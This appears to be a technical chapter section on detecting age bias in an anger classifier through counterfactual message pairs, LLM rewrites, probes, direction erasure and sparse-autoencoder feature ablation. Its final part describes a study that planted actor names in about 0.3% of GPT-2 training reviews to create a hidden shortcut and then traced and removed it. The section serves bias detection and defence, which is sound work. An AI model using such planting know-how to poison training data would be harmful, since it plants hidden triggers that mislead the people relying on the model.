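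Comparing pairs also gives a more precise estimate. Suppose log-odds vary between messages with a standard deviation of 2, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 1. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is 1.96 × 1/√200 = 0.14. Comparing 200 older messages with 200 unrelated younger ones would give a margin of 1.96 × 2 × √(2/200) = 0.39. The firm would need 1,600 unrelated messages in each group to get the same precision as 200 pairs.

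This assumes that the edit changes the voice but not the anger. That is easy to check when the edit replaces one word, and much harder when it rewrites the whole message.

### Swapping "old" for "young"

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers. Each sentence used "old" to describe people or ageing, such as "Old age is worth waiting for". They edited single words, replacing "old", "older" and "oldest" with "young", "younger" and "youngest", then ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, which labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

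The researchers report that, across all the tools, the "young" version was 1.66 times as likely to get a positive label (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.11). The swap had no significant effect on negative labels. Individually, only four of the 15 tools gave the "young" sentences significantly more positive labels. Two gave them significantly fewer negative labels, and one gave them more.

The figure of 1.66 is for word-list tools that their developers had not validated on social media, because the regression allowed the effect to vary with the type of tool. For tools that learn from labelled text, as an anger classifier does, the regression multiplies 1.66 by 0.59, which gives about 0.98, or practically no effect. The swap still strongly affected one such tool, SentiWordNet.

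A second test used adjectives that only hint at age. Díaz and colleagues took 500 common adjectives and shifted each one's word embedding by subtracting "young" and adding "old", or the reverse. In one set of embeddings, the shift toward "old" turned "stubborn" into "obstinate", and the shift toward "young" turned it into "courageous". As a control, they used the word closest to the original adjective, which in this case was also "obstinate". They put all three words into simple sentences about a man, a woman or a person doing something such as going to the movies. Compared with the control sentences, those with "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely to get a positive label, and those with "younger" adjectives were 1.09 times as likely.

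These results show that the embeddings associate youth with praise, but not that the tools made mistakes. A sentiment tool ought to score "courageous" and "obstinate" differently because only the first is a compliment. The edit changed the correct sentiment score as well as the suggested age, so this is not a valid counterfactual pair.

For the third test, the researchers trained their own classifiers to find the source of the effect. They used more than a million tweets that the developers of a tool called Sentiment140 had labelled automatically from emoticons. The classifier was a logistic regression that ignored word order. They tested it on 169 sentence pairs and recorded the average probability it gave to the positive label:

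| Training tweets | "Young" version | "Old" version | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 (0.023 to 0.111) |
| Only the 13,781 containing "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 (0.023 to 0.111) |
| All except those | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 (−0.038 to 0.050) |

The gap therefore came from the labels of tweets that contained the two words. Removing those tweets from the training data is almost guaranteed to work, because this kind of classifier gives each word its own weight and can't learn a weight for a word that isn't in the data. The small remaining gap may come from related forms such as "older". The firm could not remove every message that shows traces of the speaker's voice, because nearly all of them do.

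All three tests concern words about age rather than the speaker's age, because the speaker in both versions of each blog sentence is the same older blogger. The tools also measured sentiment rather than anger, and most were word lists that predate today's language models.

### What sentence templates control and what they miss

Díaz and colleagues had to discard about a quarter of the blog sentences they first collected, because a swap would not have worked cleanly. Templates avoid that problem. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 11 short sentences with a slot for a person, seven of which also have a slot for an emotion word. "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry" form one pair. Other pairs contrast first names common among African Americans with names common among European Americans.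 The resulting Equity Evaluation Corpus has 8,640 sentences, which they used to test 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition on emotion and sentiment in tweets.

Of the 46 systems that scored anger, 21 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men. The split was more lopsided for race, with 28 systems giving higher anger scores to sentences with African American names and 7 to those with European American names. The significant differences averaged no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest difference within a pair was 0.34.

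A baseline system trained only on the competition's own tweets did the opposite, giving slightly higher anger scores for men and for European American names. The other systems' pattern may therefore come partly from their word embeddings and emotion dictionaries. An anger classifier could pick up associations with age from the same sources.

The 12 anger systems with no significant gender difference were still sensitive to gender, but their differences cancelled out. The gap averaged 0.042 in pairs where the female version scored higher and 0.043 in pairs where the male version did. Both gaps were smaller, at 0.019 and 0.014, in the 21 systems that consistently favoured one direction. A firm that looked only at the average difference between its older and younger versions could likewise miss a model's sensitivity to age, so it should also look at how widely the differences vary.

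The number of pairs also affects whether a difference is statistically significant. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the 44 gender pairs without emotion words, 43 of the 46 anger systems showed no significant difference, even though the differences were about as large as before.

Templates change only the chosen word, and the firm could write an age version in an afternoon, with pairs such as "My grandmother is furious" and "My granddaughter is furious". But these pairs change the age of the person described, not the speaker's. The sentences are also short, name the emotion outright, and don't sound like an older or younger speaker. A model that had learned to associate "wanna" with calm and "shed" with anger could therefore pass every test.

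### Generating both voices with a language model

To change how old the speaker sounds, the firm has to rewrite whole messages, which a language model can do. The firm might take 200 messages, 50 from each combination of age and anger, and ask for three versions of each: one in an older voice, one in a younger voice, and a paraphrase that suggests no particular age. The prompt should include real messages from both age groups, so that the model can imitate them instead of relying on stereotypes. It should also tell the model to keep every fact, demand, threat and insult, and not to add mentions of pensions or grandchildren, because the test is meant to change the voice and not the subject matter.

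The firm should compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting can change more than the voice. When Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change one property of a text and nothing else, it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Their paper, *RATE*, studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models, but its method applies to any model that turns text into a number.

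In one experiment, they added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to a review's score. But when these reviews were compared with rewrites that began with a consonant, an initial vowel seemed to lower the score, because rewriting had also removed the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. The firm in the constructed example would run the same risk if rewriting a young customer's hasty message in an older voice also corrected its spelling.

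Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. For a message from a younger customer, the effect of an older voice would be

score(older rewrite) − score(that rewrite turned back into a younger voice).

Both texts have now lost their typing errors, so the correction cancels out. In the experiment with vowels, this estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added. It also stayed near zero when they tested whether a review's length affected a sentiment classifier, even as they made long reviews in the test data increasingly likely to be positive. Generating both voices from the same original serves a similar purpose in one fewer step.

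The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are the same in the older and younger versions and add the same amount to the score in each. If the language model adds courtesies only when it imitates an older customer, their effect remains in the difference between the two scores and looks like an effect of age.

### How often a rewrite changes more than the voice

No published study appears to have measured how well anger is preserved when a message is rewritten in an older or younger voice. The closest large test is in *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), where language models rewrote people's messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users aged 18 to 80. Each invented user also had many other traits, such as education, occupation and typing habits. Another language model judged that 96.6% of the rewrites kept the user's intent, 67.1% adopted the requested style,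 and 64.9% did both. In a stricter check, only about three in four kept the request with nothing added or dropped.

The researchers also compared ways of describing a user to the rewriting model, on the same 800 messages:

| Description of the user | Style adopted | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short biography | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Profile with a description of writing style | 43.5% | 98.0% |
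| Detailed profile with separate style settings | 69.2% | 96.1% |

A short biography barely changed the voice, so telling a model only that the customer is 70 may not be enough. The detailed profile changed the voice much more often but preserved the intent somewhat less well. Most of that loss came from messages that the model also had to translate, which the firm wouldn't need it to do.

A rewrite can keep the user's request but change how angry the message sounds. In an example from Doan and colleagues, the rewrite added a sarcastic remark about education bureaucrats. It passed the strict check because the user still wanted the same thing, but the pair would be useless in an anger test because the tone had changed.

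The rewrites also contained greetings, slang and emoji several times as often as real users' messages, and the researchers now recommend a limit of two such markers per message. An anger classifier might react to a caricature of a young customer that would never occur in practice. Too little change is just as much of a problem. When Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite news items, human judges could barely tell the intended age or gender.

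Other recent studies measured how rewriting changes meaning or emotion, but did not examine age. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers rewrote prompts in styles associated with women or men, and for 57 of 60 pairs, most raters judged that the task stayed the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), however, reports that language models increased positive wording by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38% when they revised essays, while human editors typically changed any category of emotion by less than 5%.

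Calm messages may be the hardest to rewrite without changing their emotional tone. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) reports that rewriting preserved positive and negative sentiment more reliably than neutral sentiment with every model and prompt tested. If the same holds for anger, rewrites of calm messages need the closest checking.

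A "neutral" paraphrase, used as a control, can also change the writer's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that language models made personal stories read more like documents, with fewer first-person pronouns and longer words. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the effect by only about a third. A neutral paraphrase of a young customer's message might therefore sound older than the original. It may also keep traces of who wrote the message. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), men used articles such as "the" slightly more than women did, by 0.52 percentage points, and the gap was still 0.46 to 0.57 points after three language models had rephrased the texts.

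The prompt for the control paraphrase shouldn't include an instruction to use a neutral tone, either. *DSIPA* (2026) reports that such an instruction noticeably changes the sentiment of human-written texts. The paraphrase has to be neutral about age but just as angry as the original.

### Checking the pairs before using them

Because these failures are common, people have to check the pairs before the firm runs its classifier on them. They should judge anger and age in separate questions, preferably with different raters for each. If a rater sees the two voices side by side and knows their purpose, the answer about one may influence the answer about the other. For anger, raters can score each version by itself on the 0–3 scale introduced earlier, without knowing that a second version exists.

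To check whether a rewrite sounds older or younger, the design in *AuthorMix* (2026) is better than asking raters to guess the writer's age. Its raters saw a rewritten text next to five sentences by each of two authors and chose the author whose style it matched. The firm could show raters five real messages from older customers and five from younger ones, all on other subjects, and ask which set the rewrite resembles. Raters would then compare the rewrite with messages from the firm's own customers rather than with their stereotypes of each age group.

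Some items should have known answers, so the firm can check the raters. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, raters also judged deliberately mismatched pairs, which an attentive person would reject. The firm could include pairs in which one version is plainly angrier, along with unedited messages from customers whose ages it knows. If raters can't judge the writers' ages from the real messages, the firm should give little weight to their judgments of the rewritten ones.

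Several people need to judge each pair of original and rewritten messages, because they may disagree about individual cases even when they agree that most rewrites are sound. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting rarely changed the meaning of scientific claims but disagreed about which claims had changed.

A second language model can check far more pairs than people can, but it may make the same mistakes about age as the model that rewrote the messages. Some of the models Lee tested treated formality as a sign of age. If the rewriting and checking models both do this, the checking model will accept a rewrite as older when it is only more formal. Adding a sentence to the prompt about writers adapting their style to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points and brought another's close to perfect,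 but it didn't detectably help the three weakest models. Telling the best model that the texts came from a college exam made it less accurate. The firm could therefore include the sentence about audience and not mention that the texts are customer complaints.

If the second model also associates age with anger, it will rate the version in the older voice as angrier even when the pair is good. The firm would then discard the pair as faulty, and the remaining pairs would make the classifier look better than it is. People should review a sample of the rejected pairs as well as the accepted ones.

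### A pair that fails

Suppose a younger customer in the constructed example writes: "This is the third time you've cancelled my delivery. Sort it out today or I'm closing my account." The language model rewrites the message in an older voice: "I do apologise for writing again, but I believe this is my third cancelled delivery. I should be so grateful if you could look into it, as I may otherwise have to think about my account."

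The younger version is "ok so that's the third time you've cancelled my delivery?? sort it today or I'm closing my account". The neutral paraphrase is "You have cancelled my delivery three times now. Fix this today or I will close my account."

The older version sounds older, but it has also turned the threat into a polite hint. For the classifier, the anger cue is gone. With style that suggests the right age 80% of the time, and a paraphrase that carries no signs of age, the scores are:

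| Version | Raters' anger (0–3) | Anger score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger voice | 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Older voice, too polite | 1 | 0.33 | −0.69 |

When only age changes, an older voice raises the model's anger score by 2.09 in log-odds. But the two versions of the message also differ in politeness, which reverses the sign, so a firm that compared only the two voices would wrongly conclude that an older voice lowers the score by 1.38.

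If the versions differed only in the age of the voice, the neutral paraphrase would score between the older and younger versions, but it scores higher than both. Something else must also have changed, probably in the older version, judging by the raters' scores.

The paraphrase can't separate the effects of politeness and age, because the older version differs from it in both. To separate them, the firm needs another control, a courteous paraphrase with the same apology and softened threat as the older version but no signs of age. The constructed model gives it 0.15, or −1.73 in log-odds. The drop from 1.73 to −1.73 is the effect of adding the apology and softening the threat. The effect of the older voice is 1.05, the amount by which the older version scores higher than the courteous paraphrase.

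The firm can then ask for a better rewrite: "This is now the third time that you have cancelled my delivery. Kindly put it right today, or I shall close my account." Raters give it a 2, and the model gives it 0.94. The rewrite is still more formal than the original, which is fine as long as the anger stays the same. Many older customers may well write politely, and a test that removed all courtesy from their voice would miss part of what the classifier responds to.

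The order of the scores won't reveal every failure, so the raters' judgements are necessary even when the scores look plausible. If politeness had lowered the older version's log-odds by only 0.5, to 2.28, the paraphrase would still score between the older and younger versions, and the firm would measure an effect of 1.59 instead of 2.09. If the paraphrase had kept the customer's youthful voice, it would have scored 0.67, the same as the younger version, and nothing would have looked out of order.

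### Analysing the differences

For each pair that passes the checks, the firm subtracts the younger version's log-odds from the older version's, then averages the differences. With 200 pairs and the standard deviation of 1 assumed earlier, an average of 2.09 would have a 95% interval from 1.95 to 2.23. If the interval ran from −0.1 to 0.1, the firm could rule out a large average effect, but not if it ran from −1 to 1.

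Language models give different wordings each time, so the firm may want three rewrites of every message in each voice. For 200 messages, that makes 600 pairs, which are not independent because the three from one message share its peculiarities. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of style rewriting, accounts for this by resampling whole source texts. To do the same, the firm would draw 200 original messages at random, allowing repeats, and take all the rewrites of each one drawn. It would then calculate the average difference, repeat the process 5,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

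The firm should publish the result both with and without the pairs that failed. Pairs in which the voice didn't change pull the average towards zero. If the voice hadn't changed in a third of the pairs, the average would fall from 2.09 to about 1.40. But excluding pairs also changes the sample, perhaps by leaving out the shortest messages, which give a rewriter few words to change.

Calm and angry messages need separate averages because an average over all the messages could hide the fact that a model reacts to age only when a message is calm. Originals by older and younger customers also need separate averages because, as Reber and colleagues point out, adding a property to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it.

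The log-odds don't measure how many decisions would change, so the firm should also count the pairs that fall on opposite sides of its threshold. In the constructed example, when style suggests the right age 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 splits no pairs, but a threshold of 0.3 splits the two versions of every calm message.

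## Looking inside the model for age

Counterfactual pairs can show that a classifier scores the same anger differently in an older and a younger voice, but not where in the model the difference arises. A firm with its own copy of the model can also examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes as it turns the text into a score. A firm that uses another company's model over the internet usually doesn't have access to these numbers.

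The activations may contain information about the speaker's age without the anger score depending on it. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text learns many features of style, and a classifier built on it may use only a few of them. The firm therefore has to check separately whether age can be read from the activations and whether the anger score depends on it.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as age, from a model's activations. To build one, the firm runs a few thousand messages through its finished anger classifier and saves the activations from one layer, without changing the classifier. It then trains a simple model, usually a logistic regression, to predict from those activations whether the speaker is over 60, and tests it on activations from other messages. If the probe predicts better than chance, that layer contains information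 correlated with age. The firm can repeat this for every layer.

But a probe also learns from data, so it can learn a shortcut of its own. Suppose an anger classifier's activations contain only the constructed example's anger cue, which is right 85% of the time, and no trace of age. A probe trained on messages with the firm's usual make-up could answer "older" whenever the cue is present. It would be right when the cue and the link between age and anger both hold, or when both fail:

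0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%.

The firm would wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned age. On balanced messages, the same probe would score 50%. The firm should therefore train and test its probes on balanced messages.

A probe can also learn to identify individual customers and associate each one with an age. To check for this, the firm can assign each customer a random age group, use it for all of that customer's messages, and train the probe again. A score above 50% on these random age groups means that the probe is identifying individual customers. The check would miss this if the firm shuffled the ages message by message. The firm can avoid the problem by testing the probe on customers who were not in its training data. It should also test the probe on messages from another channel or year, in case the probe has learned what older customers happened to write about in one batch.

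### Hiding the author's age and finding it again

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used probes to test whether a network can learn a task from text while hiding the writer's race, gender or age. For age, they used tweets by 436 people, divided into those aged 18–34 and those 35 or over. They deleted all mentions of other users, and the network had to predict whether each tweet had originally contained one. They balanced the tweets so that the right answer was unrelated to age.

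A network trained directly to predict age was right 64.8% of the time. A probe on the network trained only to detect mentions reached 59.4%, so that network contained some information about age even though detecting mentions didn't require it. Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis and promoted as a good basis for detecting emotion. That probe predicted age correctly 67.1% of the time.

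Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove the information by adversarial training. While the main network learns its task, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the author's age from the activations, and training penalises the main network whenever the adversary succeeds. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the activations no longer encoded age. But when they trained a new probe on the finished network, it still recovered age 57.3% of the time. The figures for gender and race were 58.5% and 63.1%.

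Stronger adversaries didn't reliably help. Giving the adversary five times its usual weight reduced the probe's accuracy at predicting age to 53.2%, but accuracy at detecting mentions also fell, from 74.7% without an adversary to 69.0%. With a much larger adversary, the probe reached 60.2% on age, slightly more than with no adversary. An adversary's failure to predict age during training is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost the information.

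Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the probes had found anything that would hold in other data. They repeated the experiment with 10,000 test tweets by authors who were absent from the training data, then tested the same probes on other kinds of text. The results for age were:

| Test data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
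|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection of tweets | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Same collection, shuffled ages | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The probes mostly performed close to chance on data from outside the original collection. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample. As an example, they say the word "bling" might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The phrases that most influenced the probes' predictions had no obvious connection with age or gender.

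Their evidence is weaker for age than for gender. They argue that the probes failed even on new tweets, but their two new samples of tweets had labels only for gender. The age probe did well on new authors from the original collection. It failed on hotel reviews, but the network had learned only from tweets, so its activations may be less informative about reviews for reasons unrelated to age. That failure doesn't prove that the network held no general information about age.

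The exchange still shows that a check for a confound can have a confound of its own. A probe that beats chance on one collection may have learned that collection's topics, just as an anger classifier may have learned its customers' ages. A probe score of 50% doesn't rule out age information in the activations, since Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also scored about 50% on activations that still contained age.

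### Erasing the age direction

To find out whether the anger score uses age, the firm can remove age from the activations and see whether the scores change. A linear probe gives each number in the activations a weight, and together these weights define a direction. If h is the list of activations for a message and w is the list of weights, the firm can erase that direction with a projection:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

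Here w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. After the projection, w·h′ is zero for every message, so the probe's output is the same whoever wrote it.

A layer with only two numbers is enough to show how this works. Let a be +1 if the anger cue is present and −1 if it is absent, and let g be +1 for an older style and −1 for a younger one. When style suggests the right age group 80% of the time, the constructed model computes

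log-odds of anger = 1.73a + 1.05g.

A probe trained on balanced messages would ideally give no weight to a, so w = (0, 1). Erasing this direction sets g to zero and leaves a unchanged. The score for a calm message in an older style then falls from 0.33 to 0.15, and the score for one in a younger style rises from 0.06 to 0.15. The scores change because the model was using age. If it had computed 1.73a alone, erasing g would not have changed them, even though a probe could still have read g beforehand.

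The test goes wrong if the firm trains the probe on messages with the usual make-up. The anger cue is present in 78% of older speakers' messages and 22% of younger speakers', so the probe gives it a weight of ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27. Style gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The probe's "age" direction is then nearly half anger, and erasing it changes both models:

| Model | Log-odds before | After erasing (0, 1) | After erasing (1.27, 1.39) |
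|---|---|---|---|
| Uses age | 1.73a + 1.05g | 1.73a | 0.43a − 0.39g |
| Ignores age | 1.73a | 1.73a | 0.95a − 0.86g |

Before the faulty erasure, the model ignored age and gave every calm message a score of 0.15. Afterward, it gave calm messages 0.14 in an older style and 0.48 in a younger one. The firm would wrongly conclude from the change in scores that the model had been using age, when the erasure had introduced the dependence on age.

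Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe the same failure with profession as the task and gender as the confound. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a probe gives some weight to the task's features even when the confound's own features would allow perfect accuracy. This can happen even if the task and the confound are linked only among the examples closest to the probe's dividing line, so balancing the data may not be enough.

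They tested a widely used method that trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. They started with classifiers that did not use the confound, having trained each on data in which the confound never varied, so erasure should not have affected their accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the confound was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never", accuracy fell to chance whenever the data contained any link between those words and contradiction. In two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as confounds, accuracy fell below 60%.

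Stopping the erasure earlier didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the confound was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues stopped when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. These results undermine *amnesic probing*, a test that treats a drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the classifier was using the erased property.

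The firm can check the erasure by running it on a comparison model it has trained on messages from only one age group. If that model's scores move as much as those of the model under test, the erasure is removing more than age. The firm can also erase a few random directions to see how much arbitrary damage to the activations changes the scores.

Even an accurate age direction can overlap with anger. Swearing, for example, is a sign of both youth and anger, so a model might represent the two in overlapping directions. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, erasing age removes a quarter of the anger signal (cos² 60° = 0.25), and at 45 degrees it removes half. Better erasure methods have the same problem, because any method that removes everything that predicts age must also remove whatever age and anger have in common.

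Kumar and colleagues suggest judging the result by the classifier's answers instead. Their spuriousness score compares its accuracy on conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the tested model / accuracy of the clean model)|.

In the constructed example, a model that always follows age has a spuriousness of 1. But the model that reads age from style 80% of the time has a spuriousness of 0, because its yes-or-no answers are as accurate as a clean model's. The firm should therefore check the anger scores too.

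### Training a second model to forget

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) train a second version of the language model that lacks the property of interest, instead of erasing a direction after training. They train BERT further with an adversary that penalises it for retaining, say, gender, and also train it to keep other properties that might otherwise disappear along with gender. They then compare the classifier's predictions based on the ordinary BERT with those based on the retrained version. The average difference estimates how much gender affects the predictions.

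In one experiment, Feder and colleagues used a model similar to an anger classifier. It labels sentences as anger, sadness, fear or joy, and the confound is the gender or race suggested by the name of the person described. They expanded Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates into 33,738 longer sentences and created versions in which the confound and the emotion were correlated to different degrees (0.001, 0.074 or 0.245 for gender). When they tested gender, they trained the model to keep information about race, and vice versa.

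With templates, they could check the method against a known answer by changing "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" to the same sentence about Dan and measuring how the prediction changed. They report that the forgetful model can estimate this effect without edited sentences. That would be useful for age, since a speaker's voice is much harder to edit than a name. But even the strongest of the three links is far weaker than the constructed example's 0.8, and a name in a template is a simpler cue than a speaker's style.

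The method also relies on an adversary, so the firm would have to use a new probe to check that the second model no longer encoded age. It would need another probe to check that the model still encoded information about products and complaints. Otherwise a change in the scores might have nothing to do with age.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate how the original model responds to both ordinary texts and approximate counterfactual versions of them. A firm that had already checked a large set of texts rewritten to make the speaker sound older or younger could use them to train the second model, but any flaws in the rewrites would carry over into the explanation.

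### Switching off features that people can interpret

All the methods so far require the firm to suspect age and to have some messages from people whose ages it knows. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove a confound without naming it beforehand. This is difficult because single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the language model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

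The task was to classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so there were no conflicting examples at all. The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set that feature to zero:

effect = error(feature set to zero) − error(unchanged).

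They selected the 67 features with the largest effects and examined the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted words associated with women, and switched those off. The table shows the results on test biographies balanced for gender and profession. The gender column gives the share of answers that matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal:

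| Classifier | Profession right | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After trimming and retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. Switching off neurons helped much less, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which ones. The large improvement after trimming is also good evidence that the original classifier relied on the removed features, which a probe could not have shown.

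Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They also tested a simpler method, a probe that uses only a small number of sparse features. These are the worst-group accuracies, with Marks and colleagues' own results for trimming Pythia:

| Language model | Original | Features switched off | The same, then retrained | Sparse probe |
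|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% | 43.7% | 92.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.4% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

On the larger models, most of the success depended on retraining the classifier after switching features off. The simpler probe came close to the full method on Gemma-2-2B and slightly beat it on Gemma-2-9B. Yin and colleagues' own method, which finds influential features by regression, gave similar accuracy and cut the computing time on Gemma-2-9B from 908 to 107 seconds. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

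Other researchers have turned trimming into an automatic test of how well a sparse autoencoder separates properties. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model or a probe for the confound, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses the probe version. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further gain of 1.7% in profession accuracy from autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject, again without human judgement. Selecting features by their link to gender requires gender labels, so these versions, unlike the original, require knowing the confound beforehand.

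Age would probably be harder to trim than gender. Biographies contain words such as "she" and "her", and a feature that responds to them is easy to recognise. A speaker's age may be spread over dozens of features for spelling, politeness and favourite expressions, each with a small effect. The firm could also struggle to tell whether a feature that responds to "wonderful" detects sarcasm, which is relevant to anger, or a word that older people use more often. The method requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being examined. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and some information about age could remain in that part.

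### What word scores can miss

*Attribution* methods explain a prediction more simply, by scoring how much each word contributed to it. They are popular because the result is easy to read, with the influential words highlighted in the message. LIME hides different combinations of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Integrated gradients moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way.

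Such scores can reveal a shortcut that depends on a few odd words. If "shed" raised the anger score in a message about a late parcel, the firm would have good reason to investigate. But the scores show only which words mattered, not why. If a customer writes "yes, right, the parcel came, wonderful" and the method highlights "wonderful", a reader who expects the model to detect anger may think it has detected sarcasm, although it may only be treating the word as a sign of an older speaker. When a shortcut depends on the style of a whole message, the method may also divide the effect among so many words that none stands out.

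Experiments also cast doubt on attribution methods. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) reviews earlier work in which different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In one study it cites, Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted artificial words as shortcuts and tested whether attribution methods could find them. Each method worked better for some types of shortcut than for others, and the results depended heavily on the method's settings. A firm that doesn't know what kind of shortcut its model has learned can't tell which method or setting would reveal it, so an unremarkable set of highlighted words is weak evidence that the model has no shortcut.

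### Actor names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how a shortcut passes through a model. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name if it had one. In a few of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with that of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, using three versions of each, with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor.

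With planted names in just 0.3% of the training reviews, or roughly 70 of them, accuracy changed dramatically:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a contradictory name. Accuracy on contradictory reviews still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label. In the constructed example, the link between age and anger is 90% reliable and present across all the training messages, though a speaker's style is a less distinct cue than an actor's name.

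Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching* to find the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on 200 positive reviews with the bad actor's name, then on the same reviews with a random name of the same length and gender, and saved the activations from the random-name runs. They then reran the reviews with the bad actor's name, replacing the activation of one component at a time with the saved one. If this changed the output a lot, the component was part of the shortcut.

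Most of the direct effect came from a few *attention heads* in the last layers. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended strongly to the planted name and passed on a signal that favoured one of the two labels, before the model had taken the whole review into account. The signal depended on earlier components, especially in the first layer, which seem to look up what the model has associated with the name.

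To check this account, the researchers gave the model positive reviews with a random name but inserted the activations from the bad actor's name along the route they had found. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the bad actor's name was in the text. The route therefore explains a little over half of the effect.

They then turned the finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the heads that push the output strongly towards either label. For each word or part of a word, it then calculates

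score = sum over the selected heads of (attention to the word × push towards a label in what the head copies from it).

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether these scores could distinguish planted names from random ones. The new method and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which would make it easier to choose a threshold. It also required one run of the model, while LIME required 3,000. But the comparison covered only scores for names, so it doesn't show how easily someone who had never thought of actors would notice the problem.

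Switching off the selected heads greatly weakened the shortcut. A contradictory name now lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. The model still classified only 61.8% of negative reviews correctly when they named the good actor, compared with 73.1% when they named the original actor. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that other heads can compensate for the ones switched off.

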